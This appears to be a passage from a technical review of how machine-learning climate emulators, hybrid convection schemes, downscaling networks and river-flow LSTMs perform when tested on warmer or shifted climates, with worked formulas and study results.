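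| Inputs | Runs that completed the year |
|---|---|
| Specific humidity | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Relative humidity, plus heating and moistening at the previous step | 14% |
| Relative humidity, plus wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |

Such hybrid models can also crash in the climate that supplied their training data, so warming was not the only cause. Tests outside the climate model can also be a poor guide to whether a run will finish. In the warmer climate, the networks with wind, ozone and the sun's angle had larger errors in these uncoupled tests than those with relative humidity alone, but more of their coupled runs reached the end of the year.

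Performance in the original climate was also a weak predictor of performance in the warmer one. Among networks that completed the year in both climates, excluding those with specific humidity, error in the original climate explained only 40% of the variation in error in the warmer climate for temperature, and 25% for humidity. Lin and colleagues concluded that modellers would still need training data from several simulated climates, but they had tried rewriting only humidity, not temperature or latent heat.

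Two later experiments went better. In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation*, Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) replaced only the formulas for deep convection, the tall clouds that produce heavy tropical rain. Their climate model, which had real continents, ran for five years over a sea 4 °C warmer without crashing. The typical error in average rainfall was 0.651 millimetres a day in the present climate. In the warmer climate it was 0.976 when the network received total humidity as an input and 0.845 when it received relative humidity. The task was easier than Lin and colleagues' because the network only had to copy a conventional scheme and the rest of the model's physics stayed in place.

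A loss of accuracy like this is harder to notice than a crash. Germain and colleagues could measure it because they had a reference run of the same warmer climate. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) describes both kinds of failure in ocean models, where some runs blow up and others go wrong in ways that are hard to diagnose. It adds that building physical constraints, such as conservation laws, into a component does not ensure that it will work in a new climate.

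The other experiment is the strongest evidence that training on the present climate can be enough. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep-Learning-Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*, replaced all of a climate model's cloud and convection formulas with one network. Their model also had real continents, and it simulated ten years with the sea 4 °C warmer. Rainfall, temperatures and extreme rain stayed close to those of the detailed simulation, and accuracy was no lower than in the present climate. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), a paper on a competition to design such networks, describes this as the first result of its kind.

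The network succeeded with ordinary temperature and specific humidity as inputs, so rewriting the inputs is not always necessary. It also took in the state of the air and clouds at the two previous half-hour steps, and the model became unstable without this memory. Memory alone can't explain the success, because when Lin and colleagues added information from the previous step, 86% of those runs still crashed. Han and colleagues used a different type of network, about 42 million training samples from around the world, and a small penalty for violating energy conservation. They found that training on fewer samples gave less accurate results.

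One network's success doesn't show how often networks built the same way would succeed, and Lin and colleagues found that results varied widely between networks with the same inputs. All three teams prescribed the sea temperature, so the ocean could not respond to errors in the air above it.

Warming of 4 °C is a severe test. Han and colleagues note that an earlier network by Rasp and colleagues did well at 2 °C but made large errors at 4 °C. A component that fails at 4 °C might still be usable for the next few decades.

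The direction of the change also matters. Germain and colleagues trained a second network on the warmer climate, and it worked well in both climates. They cite an earlier finding by O'Gorman and Dwyer that air outside the tropics in a warmer climate provides useful information about today's tropics. A simulation of a warmer climate can therefore cover much of the present climate, but nothing in the present climate resembles the hottest tropical air in the warmer simulation.

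### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

Warm-climate simulations take a lot of computing power, and each covers only one possible future. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues proposed a test that needs no new data, in which modellers train a component on one season and test it on the others.

To measure how far apart two sets of conditions are, they used the energy distance:

ED = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

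X and X′ are independent draws from one set, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the other. The formula compares the average gap between the sets with the average gaps within them. Suppose one set contains the values 0 and 2, and the other contains 1 and 3. The average gap between the sets is 1.5, and the average gap within each is 1, including pairs in which the same value is drawn twice. The energy distance is 2 × 1.5 − 1 − 1 = 1. If the second set contained 10 and 12 instead, the energy distance would be 18.

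Stanley-Clamp and colleagues first applied this measure to ERA5, a reanalysis of the global atmosphere. For each month from 1979 to 2025, they calculated the global averages of surface temperature, rainfall, water vapour and the height of a mid-atmosphere pressure level. They compared the months of 1979–1988 with those of each later period, then shuffled the months between the two periods 1,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a distance as large. Shuffling did so less and less often for later periods, and two other distance measures showed the same trend.

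The result is good evidence that the global averages have drifted. It is weaker evidence that the inputs to a learned component have drifted, because the component takes in one column of air at a time and may have been trained on similar columns from warmer regions.

The seasonal test also requires that networks that cope well with a change of season cope well with climate change. To check this, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues built 200 small networks of different designs that estimated monthly rainfall from the other three ERA5 variables. They trained each design on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, then trained it again on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs with lower errors in the seasonal test also had significantly lower errors in the later period.

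The link did not hold where the climate had changed too little to separate good designs from bad ones. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues say that modellers can identify such cases in advance from the ratio of test error to training error. But for climate change, calculating that ratio requires errors from the later period, which can't yet be measured for a future year such as 2060.

The main test used ClimSim, a set of training data from a ten-year simulation of a steady climate. The seven designs tested were five of the best from the competition in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, one earlier leading design and one very simple network. Each design was trained separately on each of four seasons in each of four regions, with three random starts, which gave 336 networks. Each network was tested on the three other seasons, for a total of 1,008 tests.

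Raw errors would be misleading here because some seasons are harder to predict than others. The team therefore divided the error of a network trained on season i and tested on season j by the error of the same design trained on season j:

relative error = error(trained on i, tested on j) / error(trained on j, tested on j)

Suppose a network trained on winter data has an error of 1 in winter and 3 in summer. If a network trained on summer data has an error of 2 in summer, the winter network's relative error is 3/2, or 1.5. The rest of the threefold increase comes from summer being harder to predict.

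Relative error tended to rise with energy distance in every region and for every design. The correlations by region were between 0.45 and 0.57, so distance accounted for about a fifth to a third of the variation. Some results went against the trend. Networks trained on winter data predicted radiation better in spring than in autumn. Spring was further from winter overall, but closer in the air temperatures that matter most for the heat radiation reaching the ground. For changes in cloud water, some networks trained on autumn data predicted summer better than networks trained on summer data, because the autumn data covered almost the whole summer range.

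The test by Stanley-Clamp and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to work beyond its training data. They trained each network on data from one season in one band of latitude, while Han and colleagues used data from the whole globe and all seasons. A network used for climate projections would normally have summer data too, so the seasonal test compares designs trained on limited data and does not measure the error of the finished component.

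The test also leaves out much of what climate change involves. Sunlight changes greatly between winter and summer and carbon dioxide only slightly, but the reverse will be true over the coming decades. No split of existing data contains a summer hotter than all those on record. The networks never ran inside a climate model, so the test couldn't detect the crashes Lin and colleagues found.

### Robustness and accuracy

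Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also looked for a design that would lose less accuracy between seasons. They chose the narrower task of predicting how much sunlight the ground absorbs and how much heat radiation reaches it from the air in the northern mid-latitudes.

The physical model had only 38 adjustable parameters. It calculates absorbed sunlight by multiplying the incoming sunlight by the share that passes through the air and the share that the ground doesn't reflect, with an adjustment for the sun's angle. It does this separately for clear and cloudy sky, then blends the two results according to how cloudy the air is. It calculates heat radiation in a similar way, using different formulas. This model's accuracy was the most stable across seasons, but it was the least accurate in the season used for training.

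The compositional network keeps the division into clear and cloudy sky but replaces the four formulas with four small neural networks. Each receives only the inputs relevant to its part. If the clear-sky network predicts 300 watts per square metre, the cloudy-sky network predicts 100, and the cloud weight is 0.3, the combined prediction is 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 100 = 240. The design has about 2.1 million parameters, compared with 8.4 million for a plain network. It lost less accuracy between seasons than the plain network and was much more accurate than the physical model in its training season. Both results held whichever season the team used for training. The method requires knowing how to divide the problem, and the team tested it only on radiation.

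A model can have a low relative error and still be inaccurate. A model whose error rises from 1 to 2 has a higher relative error than one whose error rises from 3 to 3.3, although the first is more accurate in both seasons. Similarly, the plain network lost accuracy faster than the more robust models but remained more accurate in every season. A larger shift could reverse that order, and the seasonal data cannot show whether warming will be large enough to reverse it.

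## Simulation tests of whole-atmosphere, scenario and regional emulators

A learned component leaves most of a climate model's physics in place, but an emulator such as ACE, the Ai2 Climate Emulator, replaces the physics of the whole atmosphere. Only a few built-in corrections stop the network from producing an impossible climate. Modellers test such emulators with the same perfect-model design.

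At each six-hour step, ACE predicts the surface pressure and the temperature, wind and water content of eight layers of air, and uses them as input for the next step. It also predicts quantities that it does not feed back, such as rainfall, evaporation and the radiation that leaves the top of the atmosphere. The user supplies the sea-surface temperature, sunlight, sea-ice cover and, since the second version, the carbon dioxide concentration. To simulate a warmer climate, the user changes one or more of these inputs, and the network predicts how the atmosphere responds.

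Two versions of ACE were trained on simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. ACE2-SHiELD learned from about 132 simulated years that used the sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels observed since 1940. ACE2-SOM learned from 120 years in which SHiELD ran over a slab ocean, a layer of water that stores heat but has no currents. Those years came from three settled climates, with one, two and four times the carbon dioxide level of 1997.

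### Where ACE worked and where it failed

ACE2-SOM did well in climates close to those it had learned from. According to Clark and colleagues, it accurately reproduced SHiELD's settled climate at three times the 1997 carbon dioxide level, which was not in its training data. It also did reasonably well in a 70-year run in which carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year and so quadrupled. In both tests, as in training, the sea was about as warm as expected for the carbon dioxide level.

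Long runs were usually stable too. ACE2-SOM ran for 1,000 years in each of four climates. A newer version did the same in three of them, but in the fourth its climate changed abruptly in year 506, after more than 730,000 steps, so a test of two or three centuries would have missed the problem. The water in the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, fell almost to zero within a year, and the global average temperature then rose by 1.6 °C in about eight years. The run did not crash, and nothing outside the emulator had changed. Clark and colleagues do not yet know the cause.

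The clearest failures came when sea temperature and carbon dioxide no longer matched. In one standard experiment, modellers warm the whole sea surface by 4 °C and leave carbon dioxide at its historical level. In SHiELD, the land warms along with the sea, but in ACE2-SHiELD the air over the sea warmed only slightly and the land cooled.

A milder experiment used the observed sea temperatures but kept carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. The near-surface air in ACE2-SHiELD warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, too little given how much the sea had warmed. The network had learned to predict from carbon dioxide much of the warming that came from the sea.

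The opposite experiment abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide while the sea is still cool. In SHiELD, the stratosphere cooled by about 7.5 °C over roughly 60 days, and the lower atmosphere warmed gradually along with the ocean. In ACE2-SOM, the stratosphere reached its final state in less than 15 days and the lower atmosphere in about 90 days. Only the ocean temperature changed at a realistic pace, because ordinary physics equations calculated it.

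Rainfall in this test also went wrong, partly because of a safeguard. ACE adjusts its rainfall so that the global water budget balances exactly:

rainfall = evaporation − increase in the water held by the air

If evaporation is 3 millimetres a day and the network adds 0.9 millimetres of water to the air in one day, the adjustment sets rainfall to 2.1 millimetres. Although its water budget balanced throughout, ACE2-SOM moistened the air far too fast, so its rainfall dropped by almost 1 millimetre a day at first, about ten times the drop in SHiELD.

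### Varying carbon dioxide independently

Clark and colleagues trace these failures to the training data, in which a warm sea and a high carbon dioxide level always occurred together, as radiation and temperature did in the evaporation example. The training data included four times the normal carbon dioxide only with a hot atmosphere, so ACE2-SOM produced a hot atmosphere whenever it received that carbon dioxide level.

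Their remedy was to run SHiELD in combinations that the climate would not produce by itself. They made nine five-year simulations in which the sea surface warmed steadily by 1 °C a year. Every 30 days they drew a new carbon dioxide concentration at random:

C = C₀ · 2ⁿ

Here n is a random number between −2 and 2, and C₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level of 363 parts per million. With C₀ = 727 and n = 1.5, the concentration is 727 × 2^1.5, or about 2,056 parts per million. A month later n might be −1, which gives 363 parts per million, while the sea has warmed by only 0.08 °C. Randomising the exponent makes sense because each doubling of carbon dioxide traps roughly the same amount of extra heat. The 30-day interval gives the stratosphere time to adjust to each new level.

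The new emulator learned from 90 simulated years: 30 from the historical simulations, 30 from the settled climates and 30 from the random-CO₂ runs. That is 25% less than ACE2-SOM and about a third less than ACE2-SHiELD. In the test with a 4 °C warmer sea, its typical error in the temperature response was 0.22 °C. After the sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, it matched SHiELD's pace of change at every level of the atmosphere. It also reproduced the fall in reflected sunlight as low clouds thinned over the oceans, although ACE has no variable for clouds. It was about as accurate overall as the two older versions in the tests they had passed.

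This is strong evidence that the older versions failed because of gaps in their training data, but it does not show that the new one can extrapolate. The random-CO₂ runs covered up to 5 °C of sea warming and concentrations from a quarter to 16 times the 1997 level, so the two tests the older versions had failed were now within the range of the training data. The new emulator had not seen those exact simulations, but it had trained on the same kind of mismatch.

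### Separating the data from the energy constraint

The new emulator also had a larger network than the old ones, produced a range of possible outcomes, used a different training objective, and included a rule that forces the global energy budget to balance. Clark and colleagues therefore trained four variants, with and without the random-CO₂ runs and with and without the energy rule, from two random starts each. To keep the comparison fair, they replaced the missing random-CO₂ data with more years from the other two sources.

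| Random-CO₂ runs in training | Energy rule | Response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Slower than in ACE2-SOM, but still too fast |
| No | Yes | Slower again, but still too fast |
| Yes | No | Close to SHiELD |
| Yes | Yes | Close to SHiELD |

The second variant had still not reached the right climate after ten simulated years. In the test with a 4 °C warmer sea, the random-CO₂ runs again made the main difference, and the energy rule had no consistent effect across the two random starts.

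The way the rule works explains why it could not replace the data. At the end of each step, it shifts the temperature everywhere by the same amount. In simplified form,

shift = (F · Δt − ΔE) / C

F is the predicted net flow of energy into the atmosphere, Δt is the six-hour step, ΔE is the predicted change in the atmosphere's energy, and C is its heat capacity, about 10 million joules per square metre per degree. If F is 5 watts per square metre, the atmosphere should gain 108,000 joules per square metre in six hours, enough to warm it by 0.011 °C. If the network predicts a warming of 0.050 °C, the rule subtracts 0.039 °C everywhere. But the network also predicts F, and if F is wrong, the rule balances the budget at the wrong temperature. A uniform shift also cannot correct an error that is large over land and small over the sea.

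The variant trained on random-CO₂ data without the energy rule still came close to conserving energy, because the network had learned from the data most of what the rule would have imposed.

In the mild test, with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, the emulator trained without random-CO₂ data did reasonably well near the surface. Its larger errors appeared only in the more extreme experiments, so the mild test alone would have given a misleading picture of these variants.

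Changing the design of the network may also help. Beucler and colleagues report the first results of AIMIP, which compares AI models' simulations of the atmosphere of 1979–2024 from observed sea temperatures. Several models reproduced its main features, but some underestimated the warming trend, and their responses diverged when the organisers warmed the sea uniformly. Clark and colleagues note that two other emulators responded more realistically than a version of ACE trained on the same reanalysis without carbon dioxide as an input. Nobody has yet tested whether those designs would also separate the effect of carbon dioxide from that of sea temperature.

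Another option is to calculate part of the response with physics. Clark and colleagues cite work by Mahesh and colleagues, who used a conventional radiation code to calculate how extra carbon dioxide changes the heating of cloudless air, then added that change to ACE's output at every step. With the sea temperature fixed, rainfall and evaporation responded as expected. The method leaves out the rapid response of clouds and has not been tested in long runs in which the sea can warm.

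### The response to patterns of sea temperature

Warming the whole sea by the same amount is a crude test, because the effect of warming on the Earth's energy budget depends on where it happens. Warming the western tropical Pacific heats the air high above the eastern Pacific. This makes the air there more stable and increases low cloud, which reflects more sunlight. Warming the eastern Pacific breaks up the low cloud, so the Earth absorbs more sunlight.

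Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), who did not help develop the emulator, tested whether ACE had learned this in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*. They mainly studied ACE2-ERA5, the version trained on the ERA5 reanalysis. They divided the ocean into 109 overlapping patches, warmed and cooled each patch by up to 2 °C in separate 12-year runs, and recorded the change in the net radiation entering the Earth. The runs totalled 2,616 simulated years, which ACE completed in a few days.

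The resulting map had the expected pattern, and it resembled the average map from five physics-based models, though the local effects were weaker. Van Loon and colleagues then used it to reconstruct the past. If the effects of separate patches add up, the radiative response in any year is roughly

R = s₁T₁ + s₂T₂ + … + s₁₀₉T₁₀₉

where T is how much warmer than usual a patch was and s is the effect per degree. As the sea warms, R should become more negative, because a warmer Earth loses more energy to space. The reconstruction from ACE2-ERA5 did not show this decline.

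A map can look right but give the wrong total when large effects cancel. Suppose one patch has an effect of −0.20 watts per square metre per degree and another has +0.10. If the first is 0.5 °C warmer than usual and the second 1 °C warmer, the total is −0.10 + 0.10 = 0. If the emulator makes a small error and estimates the first effect as −0.15, the total becomes +0.025 watts per square metre, and the Earth appears to gain energy from the warming.

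An older version of ACE produced a noisy map with the wrong sign in some important regions, but its reconstruction was still comparable to those from the physics-based models. Van Loon and colleagues suspect that its errors cancelled out.

The missing decline has several possible causes. ERA5 does not reproduce the observed trend in the Earth's energy imbalance, so the emulator's training data were flawed in this respect. The method is also sensitive to the size and sign of the patches, and the reconstruction looked more realistic when the patches were warmed by 4 °C. But ACE2-ERA5 also failed to reproduce ERA5's own year-to-year radiation, even for years in its training data, so the emulator itself caused at least part of the problem.

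Van Loon and colleagues had no exact answer to compare with, because no one can observe R directly. Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, obtained one by simulating the same patches with the physics-based model that their emulator had learned from. Several of them work on ACE, so this was not an independent test. They trained the emulator on a 51-year simulation with historical sea temperatures and constant carbon dioxide.

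The two maps had a correlation of 0.53. Random variation accounts for some of the mismatch. Global radiation varies by about 0.2 watts per square metre from year to year, so the difference between two ten-year averages has a random error of 0.2 × √(2/10), or about 0.09. The warm and cool versions of a patch differ by only about 0.032 °C when averaged over the whole ocean, so the error per degree is 0.09/0.032, or about 3. The difference between two such maps has an error of 4. Wu and colleagues counted only differences of more than 8 as significant, and still found many in the tropics. The largest were in the eastern Pacific just north of the equator.

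This emulator did reproduce the historical decline in R. The constant carbon dioxide may have helped, because any change in radiation during training could come only from the sea or from random variation. In ERA5, the sea and carbon dioxide changed together and pushed the energy balance in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues suspect that 51 years contain too few patterns of sea temperature to determine the effect of every patch. Training on the patch simulations would probably help, but anyone with those simulations would no longer need the emulator for this job. Wu and colleagues do not yet recommend using the emulator in place of the physics-based model.

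### Emission pathways without precedent

In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three emulators to predict climate directly from emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot. The training simulations covered only 1850–2014. The tests covered 2015–2023 and two pathways to 2100, one with deep emission cuts and one with very high emissions.

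The U-Net is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the map. The ConvLSTM adds a memory like that of the river models. ClimaX is a foundation model, a large network that its developers first trained on a broad archive of climate simulations so that others could adapt it to particular tasks. The table shows how much each emulator's error changed relative to a test on held-out data from 1850–2014, for simulations by the climate model EC-Earth3.

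| Emulator | Temperature, low emissions | Temperature, high emissions | Rainfall, low emissions | Rainfall, high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | −3.6% | −3.9% | +4.2% | +7.2% |
| ConvLSTM | −4.2% | −4.6% | +3.8% | +6.7% |
| ClimaX | +4.6% | +8.2% | +4.8% | +8.4% |

A second climate model gave smaller changes in the same directions. Rainfall errors grew for every emulator, especially under higher emissions. Temperature errors shrank for the two simpler networks, perhaps because steady warming is easier to predict than the ups and downs of the earlier record. ClimaX deteriorated most in all these tests but remained the most accurate of the three.

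The 8% increase looks small partly because all three emulators were already inaccurate on the historical data. Agana Navarro and colleagues report errors of 0.8 to 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators. An extra error of 0.08 raises an error of 1.0 by 8%, but it would raise an error of 0.25 by 32%. An emulator that has learned little from the historical data also has little accuracy to lose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rainfall is harder to extrapolate than temperature, but weaker evidence of how much a well-trained emulator would deteriorate.

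Agana Navarro and colleagues also warn about contaminated tests, in which the training data already contain the supposedly unseen future. Archives of climate simulations usually include runs to 2100 under several emission pathways. If developers pretrain a network on such an archive and then test it on a high-emission run from a climate model they left out, the network has already learned from similar runs what a world 4 °C warmer looks like. A good score would show that it can transfer this knowledge between climate models, but would be little evidence of how a network trained only on the past would perform.

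The contamination in their own experiment was milder. ClimaX was pretrained on historical simulations, which did not include the two future pathways, but it had probably learned how the climate models in the test behave. They suggest that its results may therefore be optimistic.

### Regional detail

Global climate models use grid cells about 100 kilometres wide, too coarse to show a valley or a city. Downscaling adds the local detail. One approach trains a network on the observed link between large-scale weather and local measurements, then applies it to a global model's projection. The network learns only from the past climate, so it has to extrapolate to the projected one.

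González-Abad and Gutiérrez (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Methods Suitable for Downscaling Global Climate Projections?*, compared two such networks, a U-Net and DeepESD, for Spain on a 5-kilometre grid. DeepESD follows its convolutional layers with separate weights for every location. They trained both networks on 1980–2010, and the two did about equally well on temperature when tested on 2011–2020. They then gave both networks the output of global models for a high-emission pathway to 2100.

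Before doing so, they corrected the global model's biases without removing its warming:

x′ = (x − Δ − m) · (s_obs / s) + m_obs + Δ

Here m and s are the global model's historical mean and standard deviation, m_obs and s_obs are the reanalysis values, and Δ is the simulated warming. Suppose the model has a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, the reanalysis has 12 °C and 3 °C, and the warming is 3 °C. A simulated future day of 17 °C becomes (17 − 3 − 10) × 3/4 + 12 + 3 = 18 °C. That day is one standard deviation above average for the future climate but two above average for the climate the network learned from. A day that is extreme for the future climate will often be outside the training range.

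The networks' changes in average temperature stayed within about 0.5 °C of the global model's. For the hottest day of the year, the U-Net underestimated the warming by up to 1.7 °C, and the gap widened over the century. DeepESD stayed closer and slightly overestimated the warming. The standard test on 2011–2020 had not revealed this difference. Repeated training runs also disagreed more about the hottest day than about the average, as expected where a network has to extrapolate most.

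González-Abad and Gutiérrez suggest that the U-Net's shared filters restrict it to functions too simple to extrapolate, but they did not test this explanation. The rainfall projections depended heavily on the training objective. Networks that predict a probability distribution for each place matched the observed extremes best in 2011–2020, but for later decades they projected more and more rain along Spain's east coast, where the global model became drier. A version of DeepESD with an extra penalty for underestimating heavy rain reproduced this drying.

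This comparison uses the global model's own change as its reference, but that change is not known to be correct. A coarse model does not resolve the Pyrenees, so a network that shifts winter warming towards the mountains may be adding real detail. This explanation is less convincing for the hottest days, where the U-Net reduced the warming over the country as a whole.

The other approach is to train on a regional climate model, a physics-based model that simulates one area in detail. Its simulations can run to 2100, so the training data can include much warmer decades. González-Abad and Gutiérrez propose pretraining on such simulations to reduce the errors they found. ACE improved with broader data, so it is reasonable to expect this to help.

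In *EnScale*, Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues (2026) took this approach for Central Europe, using simulations of a high-emission future. They trained their network on 1971–2029 and 2040–2089, then tested interpolation on the 2030s and extrapolation on the 2090s. They left the year out of the inputs so that the network could not use the date as a substitute for the climate.

This extrapolation is much shorter than the one in Spain. The network has learned from the 2080s, so the 2090s are only slightly warmer than its training data, whereas the Spanish networks had to extrapolate from 2010 to 2100. The warm training decades still matter because EnScale converts its output into degrees or millimetres by looking up a position in the distribution of training values for that place. Without an added rule for extremes, this conversion cannot return a value above the highest in the distribution,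 much like the upper limit on the flow an LSTM can predict. If the distribution ended in 2010, the conversion could not produce the temperatures of many of the hottest days of the 2090s.

### Agreement with a simulator

An emulator that passes these tests has reproduced a physics-based model, including that model's faults. SHiELD's energy budget doesn't quite balance, because its atmosphere gains 1.13 watts per square metre from no identified source. Clark and colleagues built this figure into their energy rule so that the emulator would gain the same amount. This was the right choice for an accurate copy, but the gain has no basis in the real atmosphere. Schmidt and colleagues note more generally that an emulator of this kind inherits its source's biases and is as hard to validate as the source.

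The regional models used for EnScale can produce noticeably different local weather from the same global input, partly by chance and partly because they represent clouds and land differently. Because the correct output can depend on the simulator, Schillinger and colleagues had to specify which regional model the network should imitate.

An emulator trained on observations would avoid some of these inherited faults, but the remedy that worked for ACE would be unavailable, because nobody can vary the real Earth's carbon dioxide and sea temperature independently. Beucler and colleagues add that physics-based models also can't be checked against a climate nobody has observed, and that these models give different estimates of how much the Earth will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Perfect emulators of two such models would therefore give different forecasts for 2100, even though each would pass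 a test against its own model.

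## River-flow models under artificial warming

In a perturbation test for warming, hydrologists run a river model on past weather, then run it again with the same rain but a few degrees added to each day's temperature. They check whether the difference in flow is physically possible.

The main constraint is the water balance. Over many years the water stored in soil, snow and groundwater changes little, so

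runoff = precipitation − evaporation

where evaporation includes the water that plants release. Warmer air can take up more water, so with the same precipitation, evaporation should rise and runoff should fall. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 millimetres of precipitation a year, of which 600 evaporate and 400 run off. If warming raises evaporation by 5%, to 630 millimetres, runoff falls to 370, a drop of 7.5%.

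This kind of test is more generally called metamorphic testing. *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing* (Yang and Chui, 2021) used it to judge learned models in hydrology.

### More runoff from the same rain

Wi and Steinschneider first ran the warming test in 2022, on 15 catchments that drain into California's Central Valley. They trained an LSTM on the years 1989–2003 and fitted three process-based models to the same period. They then ran the models on the weather of 2004–2013 with temperatures raised by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C. On the unaltered weather, the LSTM was the most accurate, with an average NSE of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the best process-based model.

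As the air warmed, all four models predicted less runoff in summer and more in winter. Hydrologists expect this shift in mountains, because with warming more of the precipitation falls as rain and the snow melts earlier. But in 6 of the 15 catchments, the LSTM also predicted more total runoff, although precipitation had not changed. The process-based models predicted less total runoff in every catchment.

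An increase could occur because earlier melting moves water into the cool season, when little evaporates, so less might be left to evaporate in summer. Wi and Steinschneider thought this explanation highly unlikely, mainly because field studies link warming in the United States to less runoff from the same precipitation. Melting glaciers can also increase a river's flow for some years, but these catchments have hardly any permanent ice.

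They repeated the test with an LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States. Predicted runoff increased with warming in only 27 of them (5%), all in the West. Nine of the 27 had permanent snow or ice on more than 1% of their area, where extra meltwater is plausible. Others were in southern California and Arizona, where snow plays little or no part. The broader training data probably helped, but the two tests covered different catchments, which may also explain some of the drop from 40% to 5%.

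Adding information from process-based models gave mixed results. When Wi and Steinschneider gave the Californian LSTM the evaporation calculated by one of three process-based models as an extra input, the predicted increases in flow disappeared. With evaporation from either of the other two, the increases became more common. They also trained the LSTM to predict evaporation alongside flow. It reproduced the process-based evaporation almost perfectly and predicted more of it under warming, but its predicted flow did not fall accordingly, because nothing in the network forced it to subtract the evaporated water from the water available for flow.

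Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, compared how several learned and process-based models responded to changed inputs under different training and calibration options. The learned models fitted the observed flows better in both the calibration and validation periods. However, the size of their response, and sometimes even its direction, depended on the training data. Some models also responded in the expected direction but by different amounts.

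### The size of the loss

In their 2024 study of 212 catchments around the Great Lakes, Wi and Steinschneider tested the amount as well. The test uses evaporative demand, the amount of water that would evaporate if the ground never ran short of it. Hydrologists have several formulas for demand. One of them, the Hamon formula, uses only temperature and the length of the day:

demand = 1.2 · 29.8 · H · e / (T + 273.2)

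H is the number of daylight hours, T is the temperature in °C, and e is the vapour pressure of saturated air, which rises steeply with temperature. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the energy available for evaporation:

demand = 1.1 · Δ / (Δ + γ) · R / λ

R is the net radiation reaching the ground, and λ is the energy needed to evaporate a given amount of water. Δ is the rise in e per degree of warming, and γ is nearly constant, at about 0.066 kilopascals per degree. Temperature mainly affects the fraction Δ/(Δ + γ), which cannot exceed 1. The table shows the effect of warming a 12-hour day from 10 to 14 °C.

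| | 10 °C | 14 °C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| e, in kilopascals | 1.23 | 1.60 | +30% |
| Hamon demand, in millimetres a day | 1.86 | 2.39 | +28% |
| Δ/(Δ + γ) | 0.555 | 0.611 | +10% |

With unchanged radiation, Priestley–Taylor evaporative demand rises by only about 10%. The two formulas give similar values in the present climate because warm seasons are also sunny, and the river models did about equally well with either. We therefore can't tell from past flows which formula to use for projections. Wi and Steinschneider cite several earlier studies that found that temperature-based formulas exaggerate the drying effect of warming.

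The experiment used three process-based models and three learned ones, each trained once with the Hamon formula for evaporative demand and once with the Priestley–Taylor formula. It then added 4 °C to the weather, recalculated demand with the same formula, and left everything else unchanged. In the process-based models, the median loss of average flow was 17–25% with Hamon demand and 6–9% with Priestley–Taylor demand. A learned model that had learned the role of demand should show a similar gap. The LSTM's predicted flow fell by about as much with either formula, and its median loss with Priestley–Taylor demand was 20%. Demand was one of the LSTM's nine daily weather inputs, but the model responded mostly to temperature.

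Ordinary tests did not reveal this problem. In catchments held out of training, the LSTM was far more accurate than process-based models whose parameters came from a neighbouring catchment.

Training on more catchments didn't solve the problem. The LSTM trained on 531 US catchments moved in the right direction around the Great Lakes but predicted a median loss of flow of about 25%. Its inputs included temperature, sunlight and vapour pressure, which largely determine evaporative demand, but not demand itself.

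To find out why, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of the 531 catchments that had nearly the same precipitation. When one catchment was 4 °C warmer, it had on average about 20% less flow, 20% more evaporative demand and 9% more sunlight. By the Priestley–Taylor formula, warming a catchment by 4 °C without extra sunlight raises demand by only about 11.5%. The LSTM's response to warming therefore resembles the full difference between a cool catchment and a warmer, sunnier one. This is a real-data case of the two-input evaporation example, with a median correlation of 0.85 between daily temperature and sunlight.

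Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that their test, which adds 4 °C but leaves sunlight, humidity and rain unchanged, produces weather unlike any in the training data. A learned model might do better with a climate projection whose variables are consistent with one another. But climate models also project a large rise in temperature and smaller or less certain changes in sunlight, so real warming would weaken the historical link between temperature and sunlight too. The test cannot show how much of the excess loss would remain under realistic weather.

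The process-based models are a poor standard for judging some other results. Some predicted that the lowest flows would rise, and others that they would fall. In some catchments they predicted that the midpoint of the year's flow would come as much as 60 days earlier, while the learned models predicted smaller shifts. Nobody knows which of these responses is right. The case against the LSTM is based on total runoff, for which the energy available for evaporation provides an independent argument.

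### Networks that conserve water

One of the other two learned models was a mass-conserving LSTM, whose memory cells hold amounts of water. Each day the network divides the rain among the cells and moves water between them, using fractions that add up to 1, so it neither creates nor destroys water. If a cell then holds m millimetres and the network releases a fraction o of it,

outflow = o · m

water kept for the next day = (1 − o) · m

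River flow is the sum of the outflows from every cell except the "trash cell", whose outflow never reaches the river. Suppose three cells hold 20, 10 and 8 millimetres of water and release 10%, 20% and 50% of it, respectively. The outflows are 2, 2 and 4 millimetres. If the third cell is the trash cell, the river receives 4 millimetres and the other 4 are lost.

Conserving water did not make the network respond properly to demand. Its predicted losses were much the same with both formulas, because the water balance holds even if too much water goes into the trash cell. On some days that cell released two to five times as much water as a satellite-based estimate of evaporation.

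Wi and Steinschneider therefore built a version that limits the loss to the day's evaporative demand:

flow = outflow from the other cells + max(0, trash outflow − demand)

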